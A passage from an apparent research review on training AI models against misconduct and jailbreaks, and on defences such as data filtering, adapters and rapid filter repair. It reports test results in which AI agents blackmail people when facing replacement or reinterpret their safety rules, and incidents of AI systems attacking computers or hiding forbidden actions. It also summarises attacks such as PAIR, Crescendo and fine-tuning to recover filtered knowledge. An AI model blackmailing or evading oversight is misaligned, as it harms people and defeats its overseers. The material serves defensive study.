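The next dataset, called "difficult advice", looked much less like the test. In it, a user faces the dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to achieve a reasonable goal, and asks the assistant for help. The assistant talks the problem through with the user, and has no tools and no stake in the outcome.

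| Examples added to training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenes close to the test, right action only | about 30 million | 15% |
| Scenes close to the test, with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| Scenes close to the test, with reasons | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice matched training on the largest set of near-test examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that near-test examples can make misbehaviour harder for the developer to notice, because they lower the misbehaviour score on the test without much reducing misbehaviour elsewhere.

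The advice format did little by itself, and nearly all the benefit came from the content of the answers. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's published account of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as with no added training. Kutasov and colleagues credit the ethical reasoning in the answers, which is plausible, but the rewriting may have improved them in other ways.

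### Filling gaps in safety training

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training has a gap. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, but in the blackmail test the model acted as an agent with tools. On their account, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go, with the AI turning against people.

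In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly attached to the character it had learned to play. It still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems significantly reduced misconduct, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

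A larger collection that combined documents discussing the constitution with fictional stories worked better, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and the stories narrated the character's reasons and state of mind. When the team turned the documents into question-and-answer chats, the model learned the constitution's contents less well. They think this is because a model gets most of its knowledge from documents.

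Models that had started with the constitution documents also stayed ahead of one that had not throughout reinforcement learning. But this training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the documents taught. OpenAI's reasoning training did not, which may partly explain why its documents had so little lasting effect. The two companies also used different documents, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the difference in training was responsible.

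The models were trained on all of this text after pretraining, so it can be newer than the main corpus. A developer that revises its principles can therefore teach the new version without pretraining another base model.

The fallback hypothesis applies to jailbreaks because safety training, almost by definition, doesn't cover a new form of attack. It would also help explain role-play attacks, which ask the model to stop being the character that received the safety training. If so, stories about other AI systems behaving well might make the model's substitute character safer. But what a model falls back on probably depends on the attack. In a blackmail scenario, it may fall back on the rebellious machine of science fiction. When a request is disguised as a programming exercise, it may fall back on the habit of completing code, which such stories would do little to change.

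### Principles that nobody demonstrated

To resist unseen attacks, a model needs to apply a principle to cases its training didn't demonstrate. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show how documents can help by explaining what the model's training examples have in common. They trained two copies of a base model on different documents, then on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other's to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

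The same method worked on agents that faced replacement. In two models with 32 billion parameters, training on documents about the intended principles and then on example conversations cut misconduct from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7%. Neither stage alone came close to these rates. Example conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, left misconduct at 48% and 14%. With many more such examples, however, one of the models reached nearly zero without the documents, so the documents may add little for a developer who can do a lot of post-training.

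Li and colleagues also compared plain rules with two longer versions, one that explained each rule and one that split it into many detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. The explanations were better at stopping models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify something harmful. In one model this happened 20% of the time with plain rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations. Attackers who use persuasion try to get a model to reason this way, so explanations might help against them, but the study did not include an attacker.

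The post *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar method for Gemini 3 Flash. The traits also appeared in situations the training didn't cover, and the post attributes this to the example chats.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* gives reasons for caution about all these results. Its main experiment used an invented world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on 8,192 example decisions that fitted both motives. When the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit cut that rate to 13%. In conversation, the model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it as readily as before.

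In another experiment, the example decisions covered only five of the charter's seven rules. Training on the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. This gain overstates the effect of description alone, because the charter documents included stories of models following those two rules. When the researchers replaced the stories with general descriptions, the gain shrank.

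An invented shipping charter is a hard test, since nothing else in the training data supports it. A rule against helping to poison people has much support in ordinary human writing and should be easier to extend to new cases. But the result with the 164 examples is worrying for jailbreak resistance, because assistants learn to do what users ask from very many examples. If a few of those reward compliance in a doubtful case, they may affect the model's behavior more than many documents about character. A developer also can't detect the problem by asking the model about its principles.

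Anthropic's researchers disagree about how well such training works. Kutasov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that principled training generalised well and that the company had used these methods in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post, which sets out a research team's plans, cites recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both judgements can be right, because the advice data transferred from conversations to one family of agent tests, and later models encountered situations unlike those tests.

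### Tests against jailbreaks

None of the results so far measures resistance to a hostile user. In the blackmail test, nobody asks the model to do wrong, so it only has to follow its own standards. In a jailbreak, someone tries to make harmful help look right, and a model with good principles can still be deceived about the facts. Kutasov and colleagues themselves consider it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak.

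One result in their study suggests that the two problems may be connected. The baseline reward training consisted mostly of chats in which the user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak, and it also reduced misconduct on the agent tests. Misconduct fell faster when the team added tools and more varied instructions to the same chats. Practice in refusing bad requests therefore improved the model's own conduct somewhat, but for jailbreak defence, training in good conduct would also have to make the model better at refusing bad requests.

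Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested this in *Constitutional adapters*. They had first trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on failed harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but the adapters generalised poorly to unseen jailbreaks. They then used the method from *Teaching Claude Why* to generate about 18,000 documents from Claude's constitution, some giving difficult advice and some telling stories. The documents contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks. For comparison, they used the same procedure to generate documents from a handbook that covered careful work and had no ethical content.

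They trained one adapter on each collection and attached each adapter to Qwen3.5-4B, an open assistant with 4 billion weights. They also subtracted the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter to remove whatever both had learned about style and format. The table gives attack success rates, calculated from the changes they report and averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | No adapter | Handbook | Constitution | Constitution minus handbook |
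|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates that try to reverse a refusal | 56% | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Request hidden in a coding task | 25% | 34% | 2% | 1% |
| PAIR (attacker model rewrites the request) | 44% | 99% | 19% | 3% |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | 95% | 89% | 77% | 59% |
| Crescendo (gradual multi-turn escalation) | 99% | 98% | 89% | 75% |

The first three rows are good evidence that principles can carry over to unseen attacks. Attacks that use coding tasks or scrambled templates look nothing like advice about a moral dilemma, yet the constitution adapter stopped nearly all of them. The handbook adapter made the same attacks more successful, as benign fine-tuning often does, so the ethical content must have caused the improvement.

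The multi-turn attacks still succeeded most of the time. Each step can look reasonable, and a model that judges each step by sound principles may comply with all of them. The adapters did help more than the alternatives. A safety instruction at the start of the conversation left Crescendo's success rate at 96%, and a standard method of strengthening refusals inside the model left it at 91%.

The adapters also made the model generally more cautious. With the subtracted version, the model refused harmless requests that sound harmful 10 to 18 percentage points more often, and it did worse at coding and tool use. General caution does not explain the whole benefit, because the method of strengthening refusals caused a similar rise in these refusals but gave much less protection against multi-turn attacks.

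An adapter of this kind has about 426,000 weights, and the operator can change its strength during use. It can therefore be replaced almost as easily as a runtime classifier, while influencing the answer itself. The adapters also kept working when Lowet and Kurzeja lengthened the conversation by inserting up to 65,000 tokens of a 1908 book about horses before the attack, whereas the written safety instruction lost its effect. They did not test attackers who optimise against the adapter, or the same training applied to all of a model's weights. None of their models had more than 8 billion weights.

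#### Character in pretraining, refusals at the end

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did train all the weights. They took about 10% of the documents in a pretraining collection and added a short first-person comment to each, in which an assistant reflects on the text in light of a constitution. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. To compare early with late insertion, they placed the comments throughout pretraining, only in its final stage, or both. All the models received the same post-training, a tenth of which was safety examples, including some jailbreaks.

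All three versions resisted jailbreaks better than ordinary models, on average across eight benchmarks. Adding the comments late worked at least as well as adding them early. On moral dilemmas, however, only models that had seen the comments from the start chose the risky action less often. Their advantage over models that saw them late grew with model size, from about 4 points in a smaller model to 19 points in the larger one.

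The difference between character and refusals became even clearer after further training. When the researchers trained the finished models on chemistry lessons, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. The same models kept their lead on the moral dilemmas, both after this training and when the researchers suppressed refusals inside the model, which made every version easy to jailbreak. A model can apparently keep choosing the better option in a written dilemma while helping with harmful requests. The dilemma scores come from the probabilities the model assigned to listed options, so they may be a poor guide to what it would do in practice.

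The chemistry result conflicts with SafeLM's, where altered pretraining data did reduce the damage from fine-tuning on mathematics. This might be because SafeLM's data contained actual refusals, whereas the comments mostly expressed values. Minder and colleagues also found an easier protection, though only a company that controls the later training can rely on it. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry samples brought the success rate back to about 2% for every model, whether or not its pretraining had included comments.

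## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The constitution adapters, like the other defences discussed so far, work only if something recognises that a request or an answer is harmful. A developer can avoid relying on this by removing text that teaches a dangerous subject from the pretraining data. No jailbreak can extract details the model never learned, whether it uses role-play, a cipher or a method invented after the training data was fixed.

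In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology related to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text, and then tried to extract the missing knowledge from the filtered models or put it back.

### Filtering 400 million documents

The pretraining collection had about 410 million web documents, or 500 billion tokens. Another 50 billion tokens followed in mid-training, with a larger share of scientific papers. The filter had two steps:

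1. A program looks for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the dangerous topics. About 92% of web documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks.
2. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those that score above a threshold.

The stricter version skips the second step and removes every document with two or more of the terms. Even with both steps, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. One training run took about 15,600 processor-hours, or about $31,000 at the hourly rate of $2 used for Olmo 3.

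The list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Relevant documents made up more than a third of that test set, a much higher share than on the web, so most of the web pages the list removed were probably harmless. The list alone removed 8.42% of web documents. Also requiring a classifier score above 0.5 reduced that to 0.94%.

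### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues measured the loss of knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written questions on virology and laboratory methods. The answers are harmless in themselves but related to knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. In the multiple-choice version, the model sees four answers and picks one. In the completion version, it rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

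| Filtering | Completion | Multiple choice | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 43.0% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Terms only, throughout | 24.4% | 35.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Terms only, then both steps in mid-training | 26.8% | 34.0% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both steps throughout | 25.7% | 35.3% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

On the completion test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of the remaining lead may come from test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark. The researchers had dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but the rest may still contain clues. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores, because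 practice on other multiple-choice questions raised the scores of a filtered model and the unfiltered one by the same two points.

General ability hardly changed. The higher averages in the last two rows are weak evidence that filtering improves it, because they depend heavily on one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The biology questions in MMLU are mostly at school and college level, so they could miss a loss of more specialised knowledge.

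These models had no refusal training, so the prompt attacks tested only whether the right wording could draw out knowledge. One attack gave the model 16 worked examples, and the other used GCG to find a prefix that worked across many questions. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes a chosen topic. Filtering did better than circuit breaking against the GCG prefix on average, but worse against the worked examples. Combining the defences gave the best results overall.

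### Teaching the knowledge back

An attacker who has the weights can train the model on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this with the papers behind the test questions, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of the same training, and earlier post-training defences had usually failed within several hundred steps.

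The contrast was even clearer after benign fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. SafeLM's refusals weakened considerably after training on school mathematics. Harmless training can make a model more likely to use information already in its weights, but it can't add facts missing from both the weights and the new text.

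EleutherAI, the research group that led the training, counts a filtered model as tamper-resistant in its post *Deep Ignorance* if the model still scores below the unfiltered one after the attack. A model can therefore recover part of the knowledge and still qualify. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, and hopes only that it will stop attackers who have little such data.

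Computing power would not stop attackers, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 an hour per processor. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing the test questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so collecting published papers should cost much less. Practical knowledge that nobody has published would be harder to get.

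### Why published weights are a special case

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall other people's copies or add safeguards to them, and users can keep an old version indefinitely. The developer can influence those copies only through what it built into the weights before release, and it is harder for users to teach a model dangerous knowledge it never learned than to remove its training to refuse.

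The UK AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse," The Decoder reports. Because the release of an open model can't be undone, developers have to filter its training data beforehand. If a developer later decides that another subject is dangerous, it can filter the data for its next model but can't change the copies already released.

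Targeted filtering is still far from universal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Filtering also interests companies that keep their weights private. Anthropic, for example, has used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. For these companies, the missing knowledge is a second barrier if a jailbreak gets past the deployed model's safety classifier. They could also give vetted scientists a separate database of the removed material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

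### Supplying what the model lacks

A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if it appears in the prompt. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored near chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking blocked many of these answers, but no defence or combination of defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

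The same weakness applies to anything published after the training data is fixed. A user can paste a new paper into the prompt, or a search tool can find it.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model which needs a search tool gives an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. The lead author has since changed his mind. In an autumn post, O'Brien (2026) writes that he based the argument too heavily on the chatbots of the time. Although he can program, he now gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. A capable agent could similarly help an attacker who has the right papers but lacks the skill or time to use them. O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient by itself for open-weight models and worries that his paper made it look too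 good.

### Working it out from harmless facts

A reader replying to O'Brien raised a different problem, that a model good at reasoning could reconstruct the missing knowledge from general physics and chemistry. Preventing that would mean removing the general knowledge too, or weakening the reasoning that makes the model useful. MedSafetyWorld shows a simple case of such reconstruction, in which a filtered model worked out harmful answers by reversing harmless facts.

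Developers of models trained on DNA and protein sequences, such as Evo 2, leave out the sequences of dangerous pathogens. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of such models, and that common techniques can recover it. Related organisms share much of their biology, so the remaining sequences may teach a model much of what the filter removed. Written laboratory procedures probably overlap less, but results from a 6.9-billion-weight model that struggles with college questions don't show how much a frontier model could infer.

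### Filtering at larger scale

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology. Their filter works on tokens instead of whole documents, so a history article with two sentences about a drug loses only those sentences. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

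Researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with placeholders in place of filtered text, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing the filtered model had used. With document filtering, it would need about one thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical examinations, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

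The trend is encouraging, but the largest of these models is still smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. The 7,000-fold gap also measures how well models predict text. A larger model might fall further behind in predicting medical papers and still become better at working out medical answers from its knowledge of biology.

Labelling errors could matter more as models get better at learning from a few examples. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier still works if the developer sets it to remove more text and trains with enough compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead favours confining what a model learns from harmful text to a particular set of weights, which the developer can then delete. It cites an experiment in which this kind of method worked with only half of the harmful samples labelled.

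#### Cybersecurity

The largest example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced it in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed data about cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. The filtered model solved 81.0% of tasks in Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts.

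Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Without filtering, the new version would have gained about 57 points. Filtering removed fewer than 10 of them, or about a sixth.

The Kimi K3.1 Pro model is a weak test of filtering before pretraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes it as built on the same base as K3, with most of the difference in post-training. If so, the base model may already have learned a good deal about hacking. Even a fuller filter would have difficulty removing that knowledge, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding the code and finding the mistake, which a model learns to do from ordinary programming. The detailed biology of a dangerous virus is easier to separate from the knowledge that most users need.

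### Recognising harm without having read about it

Models that have never read harmful text may be worse at noticing it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were the worst at identifying it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that as the amount of toxic text in pretraining grew, models became better at classifying toxic content and represented it more distinctly from other features. They produced more of it before post-training, but post-training methods suppressed it more easily. This benefit could decline if the share of toxic text became too large.

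The SafeLM experiments support the same conclusion, since models trained only on the safest pages were slightly less resistant to attack than models trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from that study and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones.

Filtering may work differently for knowledge and for tendencies. A model needs no particular facts to be abusive or to agree to a bad request, and it can pick up either habit from almost any conversation. But the steps of a laboratory procedure are precise, and few documents contain them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to limit broad fields of knowledge better than narrow behaviours. The explanation fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it by filtering both kinds of text from the same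 collection and comparing the effects.

Rathi and Radford tested whether missing knowledge makes refusals harder to teach. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, so a model can evidently learn that a subject is off limits without learning its details. But the models had 1.8 billion weights and the questions were openly medical, so the result may not extend to requests that an attacker has disguised.

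Filtering also makes a model's failure to recognise a dangerous request less harmful. If a filtered model doesn't recognise a disguised request for a pathogen protocol, its answer will probably be wrong. The danger returns when the attacker supplies the protocol and asks for help carrying it out, because the model then has the information and may not recognise its purpose. A developer could reduce that risk by removing laboratory methods from the training data but keeping the history of biological weapons, the laws against them and accounts of the harm they do.

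## Repairing a filter from one example of a new attack

An attack that gets past a released model's training and built-in checks keeps working until somebody changes part of the system. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for relying on making that change quickly. They noted that people had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release, and that a decade of work on similar attacks against image classifiers had made little progress. They proposed watching for successful attacks and blocking each kind after seeing a few examples, instead of looking for a filter that nobody can beat. By May 2025, Anthropic listed rapid response among its deployment safeguards.

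### From one example to a thousand

The best version of the repair has four steps:

1. The operator finds a jailbreak that got past the filter and drew a harmful answer.
2. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes new ones in the same style for other harmful requests. The researchers had it make about 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack.
3. The operator retrains the filter on the original jailbreak, the variants and an equal number of harmless requests from real conversations.
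4. The operator adjusts the score above which the filter blocks a request, so that the system's overall refusal rate stays where it was.

The variants keep the form of the attack and change the harmful content, so the filter mainly learns to recognise the form. This is less of a drawback than it would be in a base model, because the operator can retrain the filter the next day. Unlike weekly self-labelled retraining, the method starts from attacks that someone has already recognised as successful.

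The model sometimes copied the disguise but lost the harmful request inside it. Generating more variants still helped. With no variants, attacks succeeded 12% of the time after the repair, averaged over the original attacks and altered versions of them. With 1,000 attempts at variants per attack, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Which model wrote the variants mattered less, although attacks succeeded about 40% less often with the strongest model than with the weakest.

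### What the repaired filter blocked

Peng and colleagues tested six kinds of attack: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Crescendo, ciphers, a method that asks the model to attach a warning instead of refusing, and one that fills the prompt with examples of compliance. They guarded three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) with the same input filter, Meta's Llama Guard 2. They tested each repair on harmful requests that had not appeared in the examples, and on variants of the attacks that kept the basic idea but changed the disguise, for instance by using a different cipher.

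Retraining the filter after one example of each attack cut the success rate by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on the same attacks and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on altered versions. If an attack had worked 48% of the time before retraining, the original would work about 0.2% of the time afterward and an altered version about 3.2%. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have an 18% chance of at least one success with the original attack and a 96% chance with the altered one. The repair therefore works best if the operator also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

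The other four repairs were less dependable:

- **Text patterns.** A language model wrote search patterns that matched the known attacks. These cut success more than 15-fold after one example but did much worse on altered versions.
- **A simple classifier.** It compared prompts by numerical summaries of their meaning, and it also lost much of its effect on altered versions.
- **Examples shown to the filter.** The filter saw the five most similar known attacks whenever it judged a request. This carried over better to altered versions.
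- **A safety reminder.** The system added a short text to the user's prompt. This did comparatively well without variants but gained little from them.

Retraining also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests the least. The test somewhat favored retraining, because the harmless requests in training and in the test came from the same collection, WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may partly have adjusted to that collection. They also prepared the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was looking for a way around the repaired filter.

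### How long an attack stays usable

A new attack remains usable for the time it takes to notice it, plus the time to repair the filter, plus the time to deploy the repair:

T = T(notice) + T(repair) + T(deploy)

*Rapid Response* tests only whether the repair works. It assumes the operator can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, and uses a judge model to do so.

Sangfor needs 16 to 24 hours to update its guardrail, which is a realistic figure for the middle term. Ming and colleagues divide the 16 hours into about two for staff to confirm the threat and collect examples, five to generate training data, three to check it and six to retrain. If the model needs another round of training, that adds eight hours. The company used to take 40 to 90 hours to do this by hand. These figures for the current process exclude the final release review and the time before anyone notices the threat.

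Suppose attackers obtain ten harmful answers an hour with a new jailbreak. The operator notices after 48 hours, then takes another 16 hours to repair the filter and eight to deploy it. All these numbers are invented except the 16 hours.

| Case | Notice | Repair | Deploy | Usable for | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 48 h | 16 h | 8 h | 72 h | 720 |
| Repair takes half as long | 48 h | 8 h | 8 h | 64 h | 640 |
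| Noticing takes half as long | 24 h | 16 h | 8 h | 48 h | 480 |
| The model itself refuses half of the attempts that had worked | 48 h | 16 h | 8 h | 72 h | 360 |
| Nobody notices | – | – | – | no limit | no limit |

Faster repair helps least here because repair is already a small part of the total. The fourth row shows the added benefit of resistance in the model's own weights, which reduces the harm in every hour of the delay.

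If an attacker needs F hours to find a new jailbreak after each repair, they have a working one for T/(T + F) of the time. When T is 72 hours and F is three weeks, that is 12.5%. If a small alteration found in one day gets past the repair, it is 75%. Repairs that also stop altered versions of an attack are valuable mainly because they increase F.

Whether 72 hours is short enough depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs 200 answers and can use only 20 a day will have 60 when the repair arrives, but one who needs a single answer will have it in the first hour. Peng and colleagues accept that fast repair may be inadequate when one answer can directly cause serious harm. They expect it to work better if misuse takes a long series of exchanges, or if people try a new jailbreak on mild requests first and so reveal it early.

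*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds the first of these conditions into a test. In the test, the developer repairs the system every 24 hours, or sooner if a tester has obtained as many harmful answers as a real attacker could use in a day. The reasoning is that a person attempting something dangerous spends most of the day on other work and benefits from only a few answers before the repair. This seems right for problems that come up during the work, but an attacker who can list the questions beforehand could ask them all in an afternoon and save the answers.

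An attack that nobody notices is worse still. Bug bounties help when an honest person finds the attack first. Automatic monitoring may need many examples before it reacts. Sangfor's monitor, for example, alerts staff to a new category of harm only after at least 30 similar conversations. That threshold avoids many false alarms, but the monitor could miss a careful attacker who asks a single unusual question.

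### Learning from prompts that look unfamiliar

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate detecting new attacks as well as repairing the filter. They found that a version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of harmful requests in plain language but only 12% to 50% of requests disguised in one of three ways. Their filter is a version of GPT-2, an old and very small language model with 137 million weights. It treats an unfamiliar-looking prompt as a possible new attack.

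The filter turns each prompt *x* into a list of numbers, *f(x)*. From its training data, it knows the average list for safe prompts and the average for unsafe ones, written *μ* with the class *c* as a subscript. It also knows how the numbers vary together, which a matrix Σ records. It then computes the distance from the new prompt to each average:

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, measures differences relative to the normal variation. If a prompt is further from its nearer average than 99% of the training prompts are from theirs, the filter flags it as unfamiliar and updates a small set of added weights on it. In the test, the filter flagged 95.5% of jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

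Across ten attack types, AdaptiveGuard reached its best blocking rate after a median of two updates, with a range from 2 to 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four and as many as 44. Each update used one prompt and took AdaptiveGuard about 0.6 seconds. Encoded requests and requests in Zulu took longer to learn than familiar role-play templates. Even so, the repair term in the sum above is close to zero.

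The evidence that the filter can detect new attacks is less convincing. Yang and colleagues updated the filter only on flagged prompts that really were jailbreaks, and checked for false alarms only on ordinary natural-language prompts. A filter that had learned to block anything strange would have done well in these tests, but it would also block harmless questions in Zulu and harmless code. The main training prompts were also all under 100 characters, so the filter may have recognised some jailbreaks partly by their length.

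Ming and colleagues later ran AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's new threats, and its detector flagged no samples from two of the three new categories of harm. Both were kinds of misinformation in ordinary wording, so their form looked familiar. The detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the new samples from the other four threats. Looking for unusual prompts can reveal a new form of attack, but it is a poor way to find new kinds of harmful content.

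### Writing rules from each failure

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that doesn't retrain anything. After each task, a judge reads the full record, including the model's actions. If the judge finds harm, it explains what went wrong, and a language model turns the explanation into general rules. Each rule describes the situations it covers, the warning signs and the proper response. The system groups related rules under a broader one. For each new request, it adds up to three relevant rules and the broader rules above them to the model's instructions, so it can use a new rule as soon as the next task.

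The researchers tested this against two adaptive attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and the multi-turn X-Teaming. Fixed defences offered much weaker protection once an attacker could adapt to them, even if they had stopped most of a fixed set of attacks. Self-Evolving Defense did far better on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, although it began with no rules at all. Le and colleagues also added its parts one at a time:

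| What the system remembers | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | X-Teaming succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Records of successful attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% |
| Rules written from those records | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| Rules grouped under broader ones | 17.8% | 7.8% |

As with the variants in *Rapid Response*, much of the benefit came from generalizing from a few failures. The method also made the remaining jailbreaks take more attempts. In one series of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 against the undefended model, typically on the third attempt. With the rules, it succeeded on 10, with a median of 11.5 attempts.

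Self-Evolving Defense usually had a smaller advantage on GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, which were harder to jailbreak to begin with. In three of the four comparisons on these models, the best fixed defence came within four percentage points of it. A defence that learns from failures may add less when the underlying model already refuses well.

Constant updating also accounted for only part of the gain. Over a series of requests to GLM 5.2, X-Teaming succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence and 9.4% with continued updates. When Le and colleagues stopped adding rules after the first 100 requests, it succeeded 13.4% of the time over the series. The early rules evidently covered many later attempts. But the same attacker produced both the early and later attempts, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the rules would work against forms of attack invented months later.

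Some attacks succeeded because the system found no relevant rule, and others because the model had the rule and did not follow it. In one case, the model wrote that it would refuse and then supplied the harmful material. The system can also learn from an attack only after it has succeeded, and most of the early successes in the AutoDAN-Turbo series came while the memory was empty. Because the judge was the same model as the one under attack, a disguise that hid the harm from the model might also hide it from the judge, in which case the system would write no rule.

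### What frequent updates can break

A filter that keeps learning new attacks can forget what it knew before. After updates on new jailbreaks, AdaptiveGuard's median F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 85% on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. It was 80% when Yang and colleagues changed all the weights instead of the small added set. They also updated one filter on all ten attacks in turn, and it blocked 98% to 100% of them on average. But they tested each attack just after training on it and not again at the end, so the experiment does not show whether the filter still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth.

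Sangfor handles forgetting by retraining the original base model in every round on examples of all past threats. The filter's F1 score on requests in classical Chinese was 96.7% just after that repair and 96.2% five rounds later. Keeping the old examples makes each round of training larger. The company limits the growth by keeping all the samples that are difficult for the current filter and only some of the easy ones, which reduces each new batch by 30% to 50%. Starting from the base model also lets engineers discard a bad update without leaving traces of it in the next version.

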